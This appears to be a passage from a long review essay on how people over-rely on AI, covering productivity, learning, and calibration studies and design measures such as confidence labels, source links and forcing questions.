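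A developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI, and tasks vary so much that comparing one with another reveals little. The developers therefore had experience but little useful feedback. Their mistake shows that even people who know their work extremely well can be badly wrong about what AI contributes to it. It doesn't show whether they could recognise bad code, because the mistake was about their own productivity.

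METR (2026) did not find the same slowdown in a larger experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the original study, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the plausible range runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

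The real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR concludes that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of experiment can no longer reliably measure by how much.

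A developer who said in early 2025 that AI cut their working time by 20% was wrong, but one who said the same a year later may have been right or even too cautious. That estimate could have become more accurate because the tools improved, without developers becoming better judges.

Their current estimates may again be too high. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast (a 67% reduction in time). Respondents thought it increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because AI leads people to take on easy but less important tasks. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and was confident that both had overstated the added value.

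METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects they lowered their estimates because they knew how wrong the developers in the first study had been. They might also have lowered them too far, or AI might help less with the work they do.

### What expertise buys

Expertise can also make people too reluctant to follow good advice. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the trial from Pakistan that included a group without AI, physicians scored much higher with the model's help, but the model alone still outscored them by 11.5 points. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct AI alert because they have already formed a different opinion.

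An expert's own opinion is most useful when it is both accurate and independent of the AI's. Suppose a cardiologist answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about the heart correctly, but only 60% of those about skin conditions. An AI answers 85% correctly in both fields, and the two make their errors independently. Over 1,000 questions in each field, they would disagree as follows:

| Field | Disagreements | Cardiologist right | AI right |
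|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 220 | 135 | 85 |
| Skin | 430 | 90 | 340 |

On heart questions, the cardiologist should usually overrule the AI when they disagree. Doing so would correct 135 of its 150 errors but reject 85 right answers. On skin questions, overruling the AI as readily would correct 90 errors but reject 340 right answers. Expertise therefore partly protects the cardiologist in their own field, but gives them little reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's outside it.

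Even on heart questions, this protection depends on the cardiologist forming their own opinion. The advanced residents could form one from the findings in front of them, but the lawyers who cited invented cases hadn't done the research they needed to form theirs. Lee and colleagues' survey fits this pattern, since workers who felt able to do a task themselves reported thinking more critically about the AI's output. If the cardiologist reads the AI's answer first and it shapes their own, they will start to share its mistakes. Fewer of its 150 errors will then lead to a disagreement, and the cardiologist will feel surer of the errors they share because the AI agreed.

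## What remains when the AI is taken away

If regular use of AI erodes calibration, people remain worse judges of their own work even after they stop using it. This is a larger claim than saying that a chatbot makes people overconfident only while they are using it, since that problem would end when they stopped.

Skill and calibration can change separately. Suppose four bookkeepers could each reconcile 80% of accounts correctly without help, and knew it. They work with an AI for a year, and then their firm cancels the subscription.

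| Bookkeeper | Gets right alone | Expects to get right | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | Nothing |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | Skill |
| Carla | 80% | 95% | Calibration |
| Dev | 60% | 80% | Skill and calibration |

Ben has got worse and knows it, so he can ask a colleague to look over his accounts. Dev has lost just as much skill but hasn't noticed. Carla is as good as ever, but after a year of clean accounts she thinks she is better than she is. A test of skill alone can't distinguish Ben from Dev or reveal Carla's overconfidence.

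Knowing about a loss of skill doesn't undo it. If the firm renewed the subscription, Ben would have as much trouble as Dev spotting the AI's mistakes, though he would be more likely to get help.

### Practice that teaches less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school maths students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of solutions. The rest had only their textbook and notes.

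During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI (about 50 instead of 60, for example). The GPT Tutor students scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI.

Both tools ran on GPT-4, an old model that got some of the maths wrong. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied its flawed answers without fully understanding the material, so the AI's errors may explain part of the harm.

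Newer experiments suggest that people can learn less when they use an AI, even if the AI is right. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance. Adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, either alone or with the chatbot in a sidebar. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

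Part of that gap came from how Liu and colleagues chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold that was easy to meet with AI. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided pretest. Among the remaining 585 people, the gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

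How people used the AI was also associated with how well they did later. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But people chose how to use the AI, and someone who wanted to finish quickly might have both asked for answers and given up sooner on the final problems.

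These experiments are mostly about people learning less, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The erosion view also covers people like the bookkeepers, who could once do the work. Liu and colleagues cite research by Budzyń and colleagues on this kind of deskilling but describe it as correlational. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* mentions a similar 2025 finding that doctors who used AI became worse at detecting cancer on their own.

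AI can also leave people more skilled than they would have been without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use any generative AI, including a ChatGPT account already open on the computer. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students averaged about 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

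The students allowed to use AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and they most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. They made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, so the evidence about them is weak.

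The Turkish students were practising a procedure they would need in the exam, and copying a solution replaced that practice. Contractor and Reyes' students had to understand an unfamiliar topic, and an explanation could help with that. This difference may matter more than whether people use AI. Contractor and Reyes also cite work by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because the senior lawyers could tell what was worth learning from a draft. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI can also help when teachers have adapted it for a course.

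### Whether students knew

The Turkish students didn't seem to notice how AI had affected their learning. According to PsyPost, those who had used GPT Base felt they had learned as much as their classmates, although they did worse in the exam. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than students without AI, but they had done only as well. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high achievers were too optimistic.

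The GPT Base students resembled Dev, and the GPT Tutor students resembled Carla. Hints protected the GPT Tutor students' learning but not their judgment of how much they had learned, so a school that looked only at exam results would wrongly conclude that GPT Tutor had solved the problem. But the students gave impressions of their learning rather than predicted scores, so we can't calculate how many points of overconfidence either tool added.

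Ballotti (2026) found the opposite pattern in students' predictions, in an experiment at East Texas A&M University. For this doctoral dissertation, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, students watched a statistics lecture and then did practice problems. Some had AI throughout the practice, some got it only after a delay, and some never had it. All of them then predicted how well they would do on a test they would take without help.

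Students with constant access to AI predicted lower test scores than students without AI, but students with delayed access did not. Practising with AI also harmed test performance, so the students with constant access seem to have expected the harm. Ballotti had cited earlier research in which people mistook outside help for their own competence, but did not find that overconfidence here. Delaying access, which was meant to make students struggle first, did not significantly improve their learning.

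The students with constant access predicted lower scores, but they also scored lower, so their predictions weren't necessarily better calibrated. The results for learning are harder to interpret than those for predictions, because Ballotti reports small positive effects of AI-assisted practice on learning but then concludes that it did harm.

The results may differ from those in Turkey because the students were asked a different question. To predict their score on a test without help, students must think about what they can do alone, but when asked how much they learned, they may think of the practice session, which went well. Another possible reason is that the students in Texas were adults who may already have had years of practice using chatbots and taking exams without them.

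Contractor and Reyes asked their students to estimate how much access to AI had changed, or would have changed, their test scores. Students with access came close to the true effect on average, while students without access overestimated the benefit. This modestly supports the view that experience teaches people how much AI helps them. But someone could know how much AI had added to their score and still misjudge the score itself.

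| Students | Score without AI, compared with students who had no AI | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | 17% lower | They had learned as much as others |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | About the same | They had done better |
| Ballotti, constant access | Lower | They would score lower |
| Contractor and Reyes, AI allowed | 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 a week later | AI had raised scores by about the true amount |

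Students can also know that an AI is holding them back and use it anyway. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study of chess clubs. Players who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those who got only controlled, automatic help improved by 64%. Researcher Hamsa Bastani compares having the tutor on demand to having a jar of cookies in the kitchen. If people overuse AI because it is tempting, telling them about the harm may do little, because they already know about it.

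### Four weeks of judging the news

Few experiments come as close to regular use as one from the MIT Media Lab. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

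Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But people also judged new items alone at the end of each session, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the fall was on fake items, which people became more likely to believe. They got no better at recognising real news.

Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting damage than that drop, because by then people had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, with a plausible range from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. In week two it had been slightly higher than in the first session. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after talking to the chatbot caused part of the larger drop, and that people partly recovered between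 sessions.

The study had no group without AI. People who judged news items on their own for three 40-minute sessions might also have become bored and careless by the last one. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

The researchers also did not match the items for difficulty. They drew them at random from a set of 49, always with equal numbers of real and fake ones. Differences in difficulty even out over many people, but each person judged only four new items per session, so a 15-point fall is about 0.6 of an item per person. Another 28 people dropped out before the end, and if they differed from those who stayed, the results might not hold for people in general.

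The chatbot was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had removed six items that it misclassified and instructed it to argue for the truth. So the study shows what may happen to people who rely on an AI that is nearly always right, but not whether seeing it make errors would have made them more careful. People agreed with the chatbot more over time, from 20.9% of their messages at first to 28.5% by week four, which is a reasonable response to good advice. They didn't question it less, since the share of messages in which they challenged it or asked for its reasons rose from 12.8% to 17.7% by week two and was 15.6% in week four.

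MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better even as their performance declined. These were 18 people whose written answers changed from scepticism about the chatbot to saying that it had taught them something. The 15-point fall is an average across all 67 participants, so these 18 may have declined more than the rest, less, or not at all. If their own performance did decline, this would be a clear case of lost calibration.

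The categories are also rough. The researchers quote one participant, P48, as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. Participants rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100. Those ratings would be a much better basis for measuring calibration, but the main results concern accuracy.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* emphasizes how the chatbot talked to people. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). When it gave away the answer at the start, they tended to be worse at spotting fakes before the conversations (−0.31). But guiding questions were more strongly correlated with accuracy before the conversations (0.46). Some of that accuracy could reflect lessons from earlier sessions, but the chatbot may also have asked more questions of people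 who were already good at the task. People whom the chatbot asked how confident they were tended to do worse alone afterwards (−0.42), which is awkward for anyone hoping to improve calibration by asking about confidence. The researchers tested many such correlations, so some probably arose by chance.

### Keeping the AI's mistakes

People can also keep making an AI's particular errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked 199 people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. For some participants, a simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples. It labelled 50 correctly but was wrong about all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

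People with the AI misclassified 35% of those ten samples, compared with 6% for people without it. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI. On the kind of sample the AI had always got wrong, people who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others. Both groups made almost no mistakes on other samples, so the AI had not made people generally careless.

People who had used the AI followed its error even on samples it had never labelled. When dark and light cells were equally common and the rule didn't determine the label, they chose the one consistent with the AI's mistakes 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who hadn't used the AI.

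Vicente and Matute suggest that people either need time to start looking carefully again after relying on labels, or have learned a wrong rule from the AI. The results from the evenly mixed samples fit the second explanation better, since inattention alone wouldn't push people towards one label. A person who has learned a wrong rule would have no reason to feel unsure when applying it, so this could damage calibration as well as skill.

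In a further experiment, people kept making errors after the AI was taken away, even though 81% of participants said they had detected errors in its advice. Those who used the AI first misclassified 37% of the critical samples with its help and 33% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Working alone first didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. The error rate of those who did so rose from 7% to 37% on these samples once they had the AI.

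The pattern has held up in newer work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with the same kind of task. In one, people who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated, on average, that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. They still misclassified 29% of the critical samples while using it and 19% after it was gone. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but couldn't reliably tell which of its answers were wrong. Warning people about errors reduced the mistakes that persisted after the AI was gone, though it made no clear difference to how they labelled the evenly mixed samples.

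*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a related effect across several kinds of task: people who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves. In the tissue experiments, though, people were tested without the AI only a few minutes after using it, in the same sitting. The AI's error was also perfectly consistent, which made it easy to learn. Users might similarly learn an error from a chatbot that always misapplies the same tax threshold, but a chatbot that invents a different court case each time gives them no rule to learn.

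### Keeping the AI's confidence

People can pick up an AI's confidence without picking up its ability. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI and 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in each of their answers. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

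The participants were right only 64% of the time without the AI's help, and they didn't improve during the experiment. But their average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and after the AI was gone, it was still closer than it had been at the start. This happened whether the AI advised them, acted as an equal partner or made the final decision while they watched.

For most people, this made calibration worse. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence took them further from their own accuracy. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and whose confidence rises from 72% to 76% goes from 8 points overconfident to 12. At the start, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but by the last stage that link had almost disappeared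 (0.03). As with Carla, their skill hadn't changed, but their confidence had become a poorer guide to it.

People who overrated themselves and began more confident than the AI became better calibrated if their confidence moved towards the AI's. The effect therefore depends on both the user and the AI, and Li and colleagues suggest that a less confident AI might help overconfident people.

Everyone in the experiment worked with an AI, so the rise in some people's confidence could have come from practice alone. Li and colleagues reply that some of those who began above the AI's level became less confident, which a general rise wouldn't explain. But people who give unusually high ratings in one round often give lower ones in the next, with or without an AI. Comparing these results with those of a group that made all 120 predictions alone would show whether the AI caused the changes.

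Telling people after every answer whether they were right weakened the effect, and their confidence in the last stage was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. The shift persisted among people who got no feedback, presumably because nothing reminded them that they were less accurate than the AI.

A more accurate AI could make this problem worse. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and had reported that figure as its confidence, people who copied it would have ended up even further above their own accuracy of 64%. Li and colleagues tested only one level of AI accuracy, and people might dismiss a figure so far from their own. Still, even a perfectly calibrated AI may not produce well-calibrated users, because its confidence reflects only the accuracy of its own answers.

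## Changing what the AI shows and when

People can pick up an AI's mistakes and its confidence without noticing, so some designers have tried to change the AI instead of its users. A chatbot could state how sure it is, link to its sources, or hold back its answer until the user has thought about the question.

A good design would make people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers without making them accept fewer of its right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as necessary for appropriate reliance, since a design could otherwise succeed just by making people rely on the AI less. The design should also take little time to use, and its effect should last. The main chatbot experiments on these designs each took a single sitting, so they can't show whether people would ignore a confidence score or a link a month later.

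### Stating how sure the AI is

A chatbot can show its confidence as a number, in words, or by highlighting doubtful passages. Any of these can mislead people if the confidence is wrong. Suppose the shop owner who uses an AI to work out tax sees "99% confident" beside figures that are right only 95% of the time. At a 1% error rate, a $5 check prevents $4 in losses on average, so the owner skips it. At the true rate of 5%, the check would have prevented $20 in losses on average. An owner who would otherwise have checked is worse off for seeing the number.

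In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and state the chance that each answer was right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

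To study the effect of difficulty, the researchers had the models estimate the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that their estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these probabilities with the real ones from official US life tables. For the hardest version, being within one year, the models put the probability at 34.2%, but it was actually 9.6%. Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, so a confidence display would tend to reassure users too much on the questions where they most need a warning.

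The five models designed to reason before answering did much better at this task, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may be better calibrated, although Anthropic has reported that the more recent Claude Opus 5 sometimes stated answers confidently when it was unsure.

Companies can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked two models each training question several times and recorded how often each model gave the same answer. They then calculated how often answers at each level of consistency were right, and trained the models to state that figure as their confidence. For example, if a model gives the same answer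 in eight out of ten tries, and such answers are right 70% of the time, it learns to say 70%.

On school maths problems, this training cut GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUC from 0.53 to 0.76. Its answers were no more accurate overall, so only its confidence ratings improved. The gains were smaller in subjects outside the training, such as medicine and law. Models trained to rate single answers also didn't reliably get better at picking which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The experiment shows that developers can improve a model's confidence ratings, but it involved no users, so it didn't test whether people would make better use of them.

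### What people make of a confidence score

Even an accurate confidence score can mislead people who misunderstand it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought the AI's confidence meant the chance that its answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One took high confidence as a sign that the AI had already checked its answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

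Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended a starting dose five times too high. Most people also saw some indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

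A high-confidence label raised people's average rating of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. The gap between wrong and right answers was the same, also 3.62 to 3.77. There was no sign that people discounted the label when the answer was wrong. These shifts are small, and people were only rating a screenshot, without having to act on the answer. The shifts disappeared from people's ratings of trust once the researchers revealed whether the chatbot was right.

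The words a chatbot uses seem to have stronger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% on one that began "I'm completely sure it's". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found a similar preference for strong wording in several languages. Its participants saw only the start of the AI's reply and chose whether to use it or look up the answer later. They had little information besides the phrase, so the effect is probably weaker when people can read a full answer.

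Small changes in phrasing can matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of an AI's explanations. People were more confident in an answer when the AI wrote that it was "sure" than when it was "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the AI gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

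The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They did this by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match, not by running a new experiment. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But the answers people chose for themselves were no more accurate.

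The likely reason is that people had no better answer to replace a doubtful one, since the multiple-choice questions were too specialised for most of them. When they chose a different answer from the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves calibration immediately, but it improves decisions only if the person knows more than the AI or can look up the answer.

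### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single score also can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. If a chatbot describes a medicine correctly but gets the dose wrong, a highlight on the dose would show the user what to check.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini. The AI was right on four of them. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second group also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

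Language models produce words in pieces, and the researchers calculated each word's uncertainty from the probability p that the model had given to each piece:

Uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average of ln p over its pieces)

A word made of three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would therefore have an uncertainty of about 29%. This measures uncertainty about the wording, not about the fact. If a model gave "big" and "large" similar probabilities, whichever word it used would be highlighted, but a false dose that it gave a high probability would not be.

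Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often (73% of cases, versus 67% for the group shown no uncertainty information). They agreed more often with both wrong answers (57% versus 52%) and right ones (89% versus 83%). People may have assumed the unshaded words were safe to trust. Other experiments have found different effects, including one cited by Warren and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers.

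People who saw the diagram were less confident in their own answers than the group without uncertainty information (3.96 versus 4.25 out of 5), yet they also checked less. They opened links for 32% of questions rather than 56%, and searched the web for 25% rather than 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without leaving the page, but it didn't make them more accurate.

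None of the three displays clearly changed accuracy or the time people took. Accuracy was 66% without any display and between 62% and 65% with one. People who saw the diagram or the single score were less confident, which might mean they were less overconfident, but the five-point confidence scale is too coarse to measure by how much. The researchers calibrated the scores in the diagram but not the single score or the highlighting, so those last two displays might have worked better if they had been better calibrated.

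### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which should help people catch mistakes when they can check the explanation. If a chatbot says that a 15% tip on $80 is $14 because 10% is $8 and 5% is $4, anyone who adds the two numbers will find the mistake. But if it explains a point of Colorado law in three confident sentences, a reader who doesn't know the law can't check them, and may still become more convinced of the answer.

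Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of explanations and source links. They gave 308 people difficult factual and maths questions with answers from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with clickable sources, or with both.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
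|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations made people accept more of both. Sources alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

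Explanations did help when they contained contradictions that people could notice. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil conflicted with population figures that put the share closer to half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

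Which design is best depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table whatever the AI's accuracy, they would get these shares of questions right:

| Shown with the answer | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

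Showing sources alone works best with the weaker AI. A persuasive explanation is more useful with the stronger one, because there are few errors to catch and many right answers to accept. But someone who copied every answer from the stronger AI would get 90% right, and people who knew how good it was would presumably accept its answers at a higher rate than the rate used for these figures.

Adding sources didn't clearly improve calibration. When the AI was wrong, sources raised the share of people who still got the question right from 22% to 32%. They also raised average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though about two-thirds of people still got those questions wrong.

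### How often people open the sources

Links can help people check an answer only if they open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When answers came with links but no explanation, people opened sources for about 28% of them, and the rate was about the same for right and wrong answers.

People who opened a source took about twice as long (2.1 minutes versus 1.1) and got more questions right (60% versus 49%). When the AI was wrong, most of their answers were wrong too, but they were right more often than people who had links and didn't open them (37% versus 24%). Opening the links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly.

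People may open sources even less often in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month. They clicked on a source in the AI summary in 1% of visits to Google results pages that had a summary. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Many searches are for trivial facts that nobody needs to check, and people who ask a chatbot a serious question may behave differently.

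There is less evidence on chatbots. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the sources to them. The students' click rate on references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, and often agreed with answers without looking at the references.

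People say they are more careful than that. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verified answers, and reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common ways to check. Both accounts could be true, since someone who opens one source a week can say they sometimes check.

Links may also be least useful to the people who most need them. *The Decision to Verify* found that people's existing trust in chatbots best predicted whether they checked, with more trusting people checking less. Knowing more about chatbots didn't predict checking, but it made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that this knowledge helps people evaluate what they find.

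Links can make an answer more convincing even when people don't open them. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote that sources made an answer more credible, or that missing sources were a red flag. Judging answers this way is reasonable only if AI systems cite sources more when they are right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often chatbots cited sources did not correspond to how accurate they were. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real and mostly relevant, so the benefit of showing sources might shrink or reverse with a chatbot that cites fake or irrelevant ones.

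Designers could make sources easier to use by showing the relevant passage beside the claim. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links, and the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references for a preview more often than they clicked them. A preview takes seconds to read, but a chatbot could pick a passage that seems to support its claim only when read out of context.

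### Making people think first

People can ignore scores and links, but cognitive forcing functions interrupt them and require some thought before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice before chatbots were common. They made some people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, made others wait for it, and showed it to others only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit more from the designs.

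Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't reliably protect people, though it should help by giving them an opinion of their own to compare with the AI's. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the students answered and rated their confidence first, and the AI still talked many of them out of correct answers. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, but an experiment can't show whether this helps unless it compares them with people who saw the AI's answer at the start.

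Making people ask for the AI's answer also seems to have little effect if asking is easy. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people seldom admitted that they didn't know, whether the answer appeared automatically or only on request. In Ballotti's experiment, delaying access to the AI didn't clearly improve learning.

The evidence for replacing answers with questions or hints is stronger in education. In Bastani and colleagues' study, an ordinary chatbot harmed students' exam results, but GPT Tutor avoided this harm by giving hints. In the four-week MIT study, guiding questions were only correlated with a benefit.

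Outside education, interruptions may be harder to justify. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on overreliance concerns choices between right and wrong options, whereas people who write with AI want to keep working without interruption. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on AI-assisted writing in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants completed five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. GPT-4o produced a plan and a draft for each task, with deliberate errors in three of the five.

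Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan. Others had to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who considered changes accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was clear, but neither differed clearly from the people who got no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none.

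Even that result is uncertain. In the raw results, people who looked for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately, but after statistical adjustment, their odds of an accurate judgment were less than half those of people who got no questions. Drafts that contained errors were also harder to judge than other drafts in the raw results, but easier after adjustment. One of the analyses may have coded accurate judgments as inaccurate, which could explain both reversals. Some people also dropped out, leaving 45 with the assumption questions and 60 with no questions, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

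The forcing questions didn't measurably increase participants' overall workload, which is encouraging given how people felt about the 2021 designs. But participants thought the questions about changes were more helpful, even though they worked less well. Kim and colleagues' participants likewise preferred answers with both explanations and sources to answers with sources alone, although sources alone were better at preventing overreliance. A company that chose its design by asking users what they liked could easily pick a less effective one.

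### Rejecting good answers along with bad ones

Critics object that many of these designs make people warier of everything the AI writes. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a design that lowers acceptance of all answers equally makes people reject 19 right answers for every wrong one. They will then make more mistakes unless they can replace the rejected answers with better ones.

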